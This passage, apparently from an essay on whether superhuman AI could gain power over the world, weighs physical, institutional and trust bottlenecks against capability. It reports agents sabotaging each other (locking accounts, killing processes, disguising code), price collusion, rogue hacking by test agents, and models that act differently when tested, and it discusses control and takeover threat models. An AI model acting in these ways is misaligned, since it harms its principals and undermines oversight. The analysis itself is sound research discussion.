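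Agents with different instructions can end up fighting. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. The copies assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and disguised their own code as another's. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first shut the others out by force. With two of the older models, most runs ended by force or never ended. The copies pursued their own tasks at each other's expense, which counts against assuming that AIs would naturally side with other AIs.

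In a pricing game, however, agents cooperated too well. Three to eight of them sold the same goods, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using the public listings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* lists failure to coordinate, conflict and collusion as the three main categories of risk from such systems, and current agents are capable of all three.

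Anthropic attributes many of these problems to missing institutions. Over thousands of years, people developed courts, reputations, markets and peer review, which catch mistakes and lies without requiring anyone to have unusually good judgment. Agents have read about these, but a new agent has no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers how it behaved last time. Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't automatically lead to coordination.

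The Fermat runs suggest that the gap may close faster for AIs than it did for humans. Prove2Me was a modest institution, and it turned a failing team into a successful one within days. The second team used a general-purpose database instead. Designers can copy working rules to every later team, whereas people have to persuade each generation to keep its courts honest. But a map of theorems is much simpler than a legal system, and nobody has yet shown that agents can settle disputes over goals, or decide whom to trust, at the scale of a society.

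### Why corporations haven't taken over

Some groups with superhuman abilities already exist, such as corporations. Grace takes the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity and replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations can do things no individual could, and they pursue goals that never exactly match humanity's. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future long ago. They do cause real problems, but few people consider them an existential danger, so Grace thinks the argument must be missing something.

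Carlsmith replies that corporations are still limited by human abilities and guided by human values. The limit on abilities matters most for what a group *could* do. In Bostrom's terms, a corporation gains from numbers but not from speed or quality. Its best engineer thinks no faster or better than the best engineer in the world, and it can't copy her. It also competes with other corporations and with governments, which are staffed by humans too.

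Human values affect what a corporation would do, and they also limit what it can do. A company that decided to poison a city would need hundreds of employees to cooperate, and some of them would refuse or call the police. In a team of only AIs, no member would do this unless the developers had trained the agents to refuse.

Corporations have also come closer to conquest than the objection implies. By the early nineteenth century the British East India Company had an army of more than 200,000 men and ruled much of India. Like Cortés, it relied on local people, who made up most of its soldiers. The British government took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion that began in the company's army. Ordinary people with good organisation, money and allies were therefore enough to bring much of India under a company's rule.

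## What thinking cannot do without tools, materials and experiments

The East India Company conquered with muskets, gunpowder and ships that took thousands of miners, founders and shipwrights to produce. Modern tools depend on many more people. In 2009 the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. The shop model he copied cost about £4 and had more than 400 parts. His took nine months and cost nearly £1,200, and it worked for about five seconds before it began to melt. Thwaites could look up how a toaster works, but he had no refinery, no plastics factory and no practice at smelting iron.

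An AI without a body would start with even less equipment than Thwaites did. The transfer premise therefore depends on how much of human industry an AI needs, and on whether it can use or replace it.

### Thinkism

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. His main examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about every published paper. Experiments often contradict one another, and finding out why takes more experiments. Cells also grow at their own pace, so results take days, months or years, no matter how intelligent the researcher is. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

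If an AI ran its experiments inside a computer, Kelly argues, the simulations could run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone would then have to check whether the missing part mattered. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

But a model can often leave out details and still predict well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the folded shape of many proteins within minutes or hours, without simulating how they fold. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. A good model can replace many experiments, but AlphaFold first had to learn from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over roughly half a century.

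Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery a good deal, partly by asking questions no human would ask. He denies only that a superhuman system would bring instant progress. The argument from human success doesn't depend on instant progress, since humanity's effects on the world took thousands of years.

### How much a great mind could infer

The best-known case for the power of thought alone is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change carries one bit of information. After about seven weeks people have received a picture of 4,194,304 bits. The next picture starts ten years later. Physicists use the time between pictures to think, and from the first few they work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and how those objects move. The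 senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens running Earth as a simulation.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. His reasoning is that each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million. A webcam picture contains millions of bits, while the basic equations of physics fit on a page.

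A computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that data help only if they bear on the question. A photograph taken with the lens cap on is useless, however many megapixels it has. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes the point exact. For two theories A and B:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

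If both theories predict the same pictures, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however well anyone reasons. According to Newton, two 100-gram apples hanging half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Webcam footage of the apples would therefore look the same whether or not they attract each other. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

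titotal also plays a trick on the reader by including pictures of an apple and some grass and then revealing that both came from computer graphics software. Neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or general relativity, so nobody could have deduced either theory from the pictures.

The two writers disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims that general relativity would come up as a hypothesis, while titotal argues against the stronger claim that the AI would think it fairly likely. A mind that can list every simple theory may well list the right one. But a long list of theories it can't choose between is little use for building anything, so Yudkowsky's weaker claim adds little to the argument from human success.

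Even the humans in the story don't succeed by thought alone. They persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, read the aliens' physics papers, send orders to alien laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials, whose contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three alien days, which is half a billion years for the humans. The story is about a mind that makes far better use of existing experiments and equipment than their owners do. A real AI could be in a similar position, since it would start with most of published science. titotal agrees that such an AI would be nowhere near as constrained as one with a few pictures.

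### Building, testing and politics

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a similar case about economic growth. Some people expect superintelligent AI to raise growth in rich countries from 2 or 3 percent a year to 10 percent or more, which would double the economy about every seven years. Fukuyama doubts this because he doesn't think a lack of intelligence limits growth today. A machine may design a better mousetrap, but someone has to make it. New products also come from trying a design, watching it fail and changing it. In his view, the success of companies like Google has misled people, because software can reach new users without much new physical equipment.

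Fukuyama's best example is political. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good city water system looks like. But residents don't want to pay more for water, water workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, business owners object to having their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama argues that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

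Able people sometimes overcome practical and political obstacles. In 1993 the water authority of Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, was losing about 70 percent of its water to leaks and theft. Under its director, Ek Sonn Chan, it cut losses to about 6 percent over the next fifteen years or so, and made powerful customers pay their bills. Good planning and persuasion clearly helped, and an AI might be good at both. But Ek also had foreign loans and the legal authority to cut off people who refused to pay.

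Fukuyama also thinks that no superintelligence could simulate materials well enough to replace trial and error. He may be right, but carmakers already simulate many crashes of a design before they crash a real car. Better simulations can save years of testing even if the final tests are still necessary.

### Why Amodei still expects fast progress

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, accepts most of these limits and still expects very fast progress. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, Amodei argues, people should ask what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful, and suggests five things:

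- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments are slow to change.
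- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei even agrees with Kelly about colliders, and doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than today's, except by getting a bigger collider built sooner. Amodei and Kelly disagree mainly about what happens over several years. Amodei regards only physical laws as absolute limits, and expects AI to find ways around many of the others, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

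Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He bases this on the idea that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or change living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Amodei thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many came from small projects that few thought promising. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

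A lack of data and experimental evidence also delayed CRISPR, however. In 2005 biologists noticed that parts of these bacterial sequences matched viral DNA, which they could see only because others had sequenced enough viruses by then. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria from infection. Hindsight also makes it easy to see which neglected ideas deserved more attention and to forget those that led nowhere. A tenfold increase is still possible, but the history of CRISPR is weaker support for it than it first appears.

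Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and approval took until December. Amodei argues that most trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers have to measure a small benefit precisely. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs only about a ninth as many. An AI that found more effective drugs would therefore shorten the trials as well as the search. Trials of a drug against ageing would shorten less, because the benefit may take decades to appear.

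### How far faster thinking speeds up a project

A simple example shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with 60 percent of the time spent on thinking and 40 percent on experiments. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as the researchers, and better design shortens the experiments by a factor of *e*, the project takes:

years = 6/*s* + 4/*e*

If thinking is 100 times as fast and the experiments are unchanged, the project takes 0.06 + 4, or 4.06 years. Faster thinking alone cannot bring it below four years. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup, which cuts the project to 4.6 years. If thinking is 100 times as fast and better design also halves the time spent on experiments, the project takes 0.06 + 2, or 2.06 years.

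The balance between thinking and experiments makes a large difference:

| Share of the ten years spent thinking | Thinking 100 times as fast | Experiments halved as well |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.20 years | 0.15 years |
| 60 percent | 4.06 years | 2.06 years |
| 10 percent | 9.01 years | 4.51 years |

Kelly and Fukuyama are right that faster thinking soon stops helping, and where experiments take up most of the time it hardly helps. But faster thinking still more than halves the length of the project in the main example, and doing the same for thousands of projects would transform science. Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains come from spending less time on experiments. To achieve the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology and finish the project in one year, an AI would have to cut the experiments from four years to about 11 months. So his forecast depends much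 more on how well an AI chooses and designs experiments than on how fast it thinks.

Researchers often think and experiment at the same time, rather than in separate stages as in the example. An AI could also drop a slow project for one that needs fewer experiments.

### Digital tools

AI systems already use digital tools well. A program gives feedback within seconds, and a mistake in a test copy does almost no harm. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a group that tests AI systems, measured software tasks by how long they take skilled people. The best agent then could complete about half of the tasks that take people around an hour, and this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached a full working day by December 2026, and the best agents have gone beyond that, as in the work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

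In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had no active defenders. Skill with digital tools can affect more than computers, because people use computers to move money, order goods and run machinery.

### Laboratories and robots

Automated laboratories let an AI run physical experiments through software. In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026, GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent from the best earlier method. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals. This fits Amodei's view of experiments, since the robots could test thousands of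 mixtures at once but each round had to wait for the one before.

Fast experiments are not much use if the system misreads the results. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Chemists who reviewed the data argued that none of the materials was new, and that the researchers had concluded otherwise largely because the software misinterpreted the X-ray measurements.

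Robots outside the laboratory operate in much less orderly surroundings. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed its tasks in about half the other team's time. At that point Claude could not do the work alone, and got stuck even on connecting to the robot.

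Less than a year later, Claude could do most of the work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed four programming tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds on average. The same tasks had taken the human team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

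The robot still failed to fetch the ball. Opus 4.7 got the robot into position behind the ball, but controlled the push too poorly to return the ball to the start. People using a hand-held controller could do this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting each push. The model was far faster at writing software for the robot, but worse at the only part that required delicate physical movement. The exact ratios mean little because the comparison involved just two small teams of beginners. Ilie and colleagues add that a researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball, and they think current models could too with more time and support.

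### Shops run by AI

Running a small shop takes planning, bargaining, a good memory and some understanding of physical things. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (Willison, *Project Vend*). It could take notes, search the web and talk to customers. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

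For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock list showing what each item had cost. The company also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, nobody can say how much each helped.

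Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. People still had to deliver the goods, stack the shelves and approve every purchase.

Andon Labs, the AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on the project, has since opened larger businesses. At its Stockholm café, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and sometimes failed to order bread in time. Within about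 a month, it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café made in sales. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco did little better under Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. The shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 within about five months, according to a reporter from the news site SFGate quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

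Models do much better in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, they run a simulated vending machine for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of, which probably wouldn't have included exploding eggs. The real shops aren't a fair test of AI against people, because no human manager ran the same shop with the same budget, and many new cafés lose money at first.

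### Acting through other people

An AI without a body can still hire people to do physical work. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent in charge of the café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Luna hired two full-time workers for the San Francisco shop. These arrangements still depend on human organisations, because Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

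Luna also started the process that led to one worker's dismissal. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

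Human workers can make up for many of an AI's physical weaknesses. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it, but Carson could see that it wasn't a coaster. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", according to Slashdot. This makes the shop a poor example of what an AI can do alone, but human leaders depend on other people in the same way, and Cortés didn't need to be a good swordsman as long as thousands of people fought for him.

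Hiring people is slower than using software because they work at human speed, however fast the AI directing them thinks. The AI would also need money and a way to pay wages, and would have to persuade workers to do what it asked. A large secret project would be especially difficult because many workers would have to keep quiet or not understand what they were building. An openly useful project would be much easier, since companies already pay thousands of people to build factories.

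### Chip plants and power

AI systems also depend on people to make and maintain the computers they run on. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Most of the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached full-scale production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the same chips in Taiwan. An AI might shorten the planning, but the building would still have to be put up, the machines delivered and the production line tested.

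Computers also break down. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Faulty chips and memory caused almost half of the stops. Software restarted the training automatically nearly every time, but somebody has to replace the parts that fail. Data centres also need electricity, cooling and spare equipment, all of which come from industries that people run.

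An AI could have large effects despite this dependence. No human makes everything they use, and people in cities have achieved a great deal while relying on farmers for food. An AI can use human industry without being able to rebuild it, as long as people willingly supply chips and power. Doing without people would be much harder, because robots would have to take over the mines, chip plants, power stations and repair work before too many of the existing chips failed.

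## How an AI's position differs from that of early humans

The people who supply an AI's chips and power can also cut them off. The animals that early humans hunted could be dangerous, but they couldn't own the hunters, test their weapons before a hunt, or agree to keep flint away from them. An AI starts out as a company's property, among organised people who have tools, laws and armies, and many of these people have read warnings about AI.

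Other differences favour the AI. Early humans had to discover nearly everything for themselves, while an AI starts with the written record, working factories and billions of people who will do things for pay. The transfer premise therefore depends on how much access people give an AI to these resources, and whether they could withdraw it.

### Chimpanzees did not design humans

Carlsmith thinks the most important weakness of the species comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. AI developers choose what a model learns from, which behaviour to reward, how to test the result and whether to release it. With that kind of influence over early humans, chimpanzees could have bred them to live in small groups and to fear chimpanzees.

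Developers intend to control this process, but Carlsmith leaves open whether their control will be good enough, and finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Developers reward certain behaviour, and training makes the model behave that way more often, but they don't write its aims into it directly. Models with different aims can behave the same way in training and differently later. The usual example is that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex rather than for descendants, and they later invented contraception. Unlike natural selection, developers can look ahead, test a model and retrain it, though their tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested.

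People have lost control of much simpler creatures. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybees to Brazil to breed a bee better suited to the tropics. The next year 26 swarms escaped, and their aggressive descendants reached Texas in 1990. The bees had no plan to escape. Carlsmith similarly notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up even though it isn't trying to spread. An AI that resisted its owners' attempts to contain it would be harder to control than either. Developers have already had trouble with AI agents during testing. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions hacking by hundreds of "rogue" OpenAI test agents in July 2026.

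Designers can also decide how capable a system should be, whereas chimpanzees had no control over how intelligent humans became. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though it also describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. But such limits affect whether anyone builds a superintelligent AI, while the argument from human success is about what one could do if it were built.

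### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the species comparison more fundamentally. They argue that we should focus on power, and that we can learn little about it by comparing the intelligence of species. Like Grace, they attribute modern people's power to knowledge and technology rather than better brains. By that standard, modern humans, who can change the planet's climate, are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

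Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared path to disaster into two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems power and that power leads to a loss of human control. They think people who worry about superintelligence give up too early on preventing the first step, and so put all their effort into ensuring that very powerful systems have good aims. They would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power, with methods engineers already use. For example, an AI that pays a hospital's bills needs access to the invoices and to one account with a spending limit, but not to patient records or the codes to the pharmacy. Auditors can check its work, and an automatic cut-off can stop it if it starts paying unusual sums.

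Their history of human power fits the evidence on cumulative culture well. But technology also came from people who thought, experimented and shared what they learned. If an AI could do these things much better, human history would be a reason to expect powerful new technology from it, but much less reason to expect the AI to control that technology. The distinction between capability and power is therefore a good objection to the claim that a very capable AI would automatically be powerful, but not to the claim that its work would make somebody powerful.

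### Access, wages and trust

Grace argues that a capable AI might have little power of its own. If people get most of their power from their society, that power depends on whether they have a job, get paid, can vote or are president. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the same technology that everyone else can buy, not technology that is twice as good.

An AI might not profit from its own inventions. A human engineer who designs a better pump gets a salary, which they can save, invest or spend on a political campaign, but if an AI designs the pump, the AI's owner gets the money. Grace sees no reason to expect AI systems to receive wages, since they presumably don't need pay to do the work they were trained for. They also can't own property or vote. An AI could still gain a little influence through the work itself, for example by writing advertisements that sell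 the product and also slightly advance some aim of its own.

Employers may also hesitate to trust an AI. Grace points out that a system with slightly wrong aims does worse work, and that even a system with the right aims is a risky choice if nobody can check them. Suppose an AI purchasing manager would save a company $50,000 a year more than a human would, but the owners think it has a 1 percent chance each year of making a $10 million mistake. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so they should hire the human. If a few years of good behaviour elsewhere convince them that the chance is only 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and they should choose the AI. Such distrust slows the adoption of AI, but it fades as systems build a good record, even if that record doesn't reliably predict what they would do with more power.

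Capable people have sometimes gained power despite starting without rights. Medieval rulers of Egypt bought boys as slaves, trained them as elite soldiers called Mamluks and usually freed them afterwards. The rulers came to depend on them. In 1250 a group of Mamluks killed the sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. They had bodies, weapons and one another's loyalty, which an AI may lack. Still, their rise suggests that legal ownership gives owners little protection once they depend on those they own.

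### People equipped with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is a mistake to compare an AI with an unaided human, because people will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. Grace makes the same point with art. An AI agent that made pictures by itself would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

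Grace lists three advantages that an independent AI might keep over a person with an equally good tool. First, such a tool may not exist if developers can't build the ability without also creating an agent. Second, an agent can keep the final goal in view at every step, whereas a tool handles one part of a job without any representation of the job's purpose. Third, using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. For example, people who can do sums in their heads do them more often. Grace thinks the third advantage matters least for big decisions, because someone buying a house can easily spare a minute to get out a calculator.

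In 1998 Kasparov helped start a partnership of this kind, "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In a 2005 online tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computer help. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner can hardly improve their play. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but consider chess unusual because it rewards very fast calculation. When a real task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

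Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander and his co-authors reply that there is no reason to put the ceiling at the human level. Someone setting the limit in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters later beat. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought human ability was fixed. They argue that people get better as their tools improve, so advances in AI improve human performance as well as AI performance.

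AI systems have since roughly caught up with superforecasters, but mostly with those who worked alone, so the prediction about teams with tools remains untested. The open problems in mathematics fit the theory less well. They took weeks or years of human thought rather than split-second reactions, and in many cases an AI solved the problem after a single request, with the person who made the request adding little to the proof.

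The comparison also risks becoming true by definition. If a manager approves whatever an AI proposes, the pair counts as a person with AI, yet the AI makes all the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that requiring a human to approve every action would either lead to the human approving actions without scrutiny or lose out to a faster, less safe method. They therefore prefer monitoring, audits and automatic limits. These can keep people in charge only while somebody understands the system well enough to set the limits and notice when something is wrong.

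People with AI can match an AI acting alone only if their own AI is on their side. Alexander and his co-authors compare this to espionage. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. They agree that outside controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, mainly because the controls give people more time. For much more capable systems, they would rather avoid having an enemy at all. Looking at early humans can't settle this part of the disagreement, because their prey never had human advisers.

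### Whether people will hand over access

The main reply is that people will lift all these restrictions because AI is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do this carefully. They argue that if a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and closed.

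The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of AI adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. The group cares most about AI laboratories, governments and armed forces because it thinks they could change the world even if hospitals stayed cautious.

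Narayanan and Kapoor answer that figures on who uses AI don't show what people use it for. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The correction is fair, but figures from 2024 are weak evidence about models as capable as those of late 2026. Their essay also sets aside military AI, which leaves out one of the three groups that worry their critics most.

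AI laboratories have already handed a great deal of work to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026 and that this speeds up work on the next model. This is one company's own figure, and it measures code rather than decisions, so people may still choose what to build and check the result. Mistakes in code are also fairly easy to find, so people could adopt AI quickly for programming and still be cautious elsewhere. But writing code that trains the next model is not a low-stakes use. AI systems already have access to the work that most shapes their successors, whether or not they first proved reliable.

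Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI would remove the remaining barriers, even if AI systems did improve themselves. Many limits on an AI's power come from laws, customers and institutions, so an AI can't remove them by changing its own design. This doesn't rule out changing the institutions, however. The AI Futures Project expects laboratories to use superintelligent AI to persuade governments to cut red tape. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems come to improve themselves.

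### The dispute over giving AI decisions

Access to work is different from authority over people, which the leaders of AI companies argued about in public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The usual argument is that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, if an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, it would be irrational or even wrong to refuse it control.

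Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracies. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. On the day the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

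The distinction is clear in simple cases, since a self-driving car does not set the speed limit. It is less clear when AI systems take on many tasks. Suppose a transport ministry has AI systems draft its rules, predict their effects, decide which firms to inspect and answer complaints, while officials sign whatever they receive. Each of these is a task, but together they make up most of the ministry's work. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. In that case, nobody would have decided to hand over power, but people would have trouble taking it back.

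Several other people in or near the industry think a handover is likely, though few of them welcome it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson, he told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry accept the idea because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good, and urged them to reject it. He has since published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but saw no other possibility once superintelligence arrived. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have nothing better to offer, and that every alternative is at least as bad except not building superintelligent AI.

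This evidence shows opinions in one industry, not that anyone has given away power. Some of the sources are anonymous, and the executives are commercial rivals. The estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover is a guess by one writer, Teslo, which Williams (2026) repeats in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei say in public that people should stay in control, and governments and voters may insist on it. Even so, the dispute makes it hard to assume that people will always guard their authority. An AI might therefore be offered power, whereas early humans had to take it from other animals.

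### Drives that evolution gave humans

An AI may also differ from early humans in its motives. Natural selection shaped humans to survive and compete for food, mates and rank. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI would have no such drives because it never had to evolve. Intelligence helped our ancestors dominate one another, but in their view intelligence, like an animal's horns, doesn't itself produce the wish to dominate.

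In humans, intelligence came with drives such as ambition and fear of death. An AI could be intelligent without these drives, but its designers don't intend all of its behaviour. A language model learns from text written by people who have the drives, and it can imitate them as easily as it imitates politeness. Later training can discourage this imitation but doesn't give designers full control over it.

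Selection might also give AI systems drives of their own. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies would favour AI systems that were selfish and good at spreading. Selection needs only copies that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many copies they leave. AI models meet these conditions loosely, since developers build on successful models and abandon the others. But the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who examined Hendrycks's argument in their 2024 paper *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that the traits selection favours depend on who or what does the selecting. An animal that gives up its food in the wild leaves fewer offspring, but on a farm the breeder decides which animals reproduce, and often prefers docile ones.

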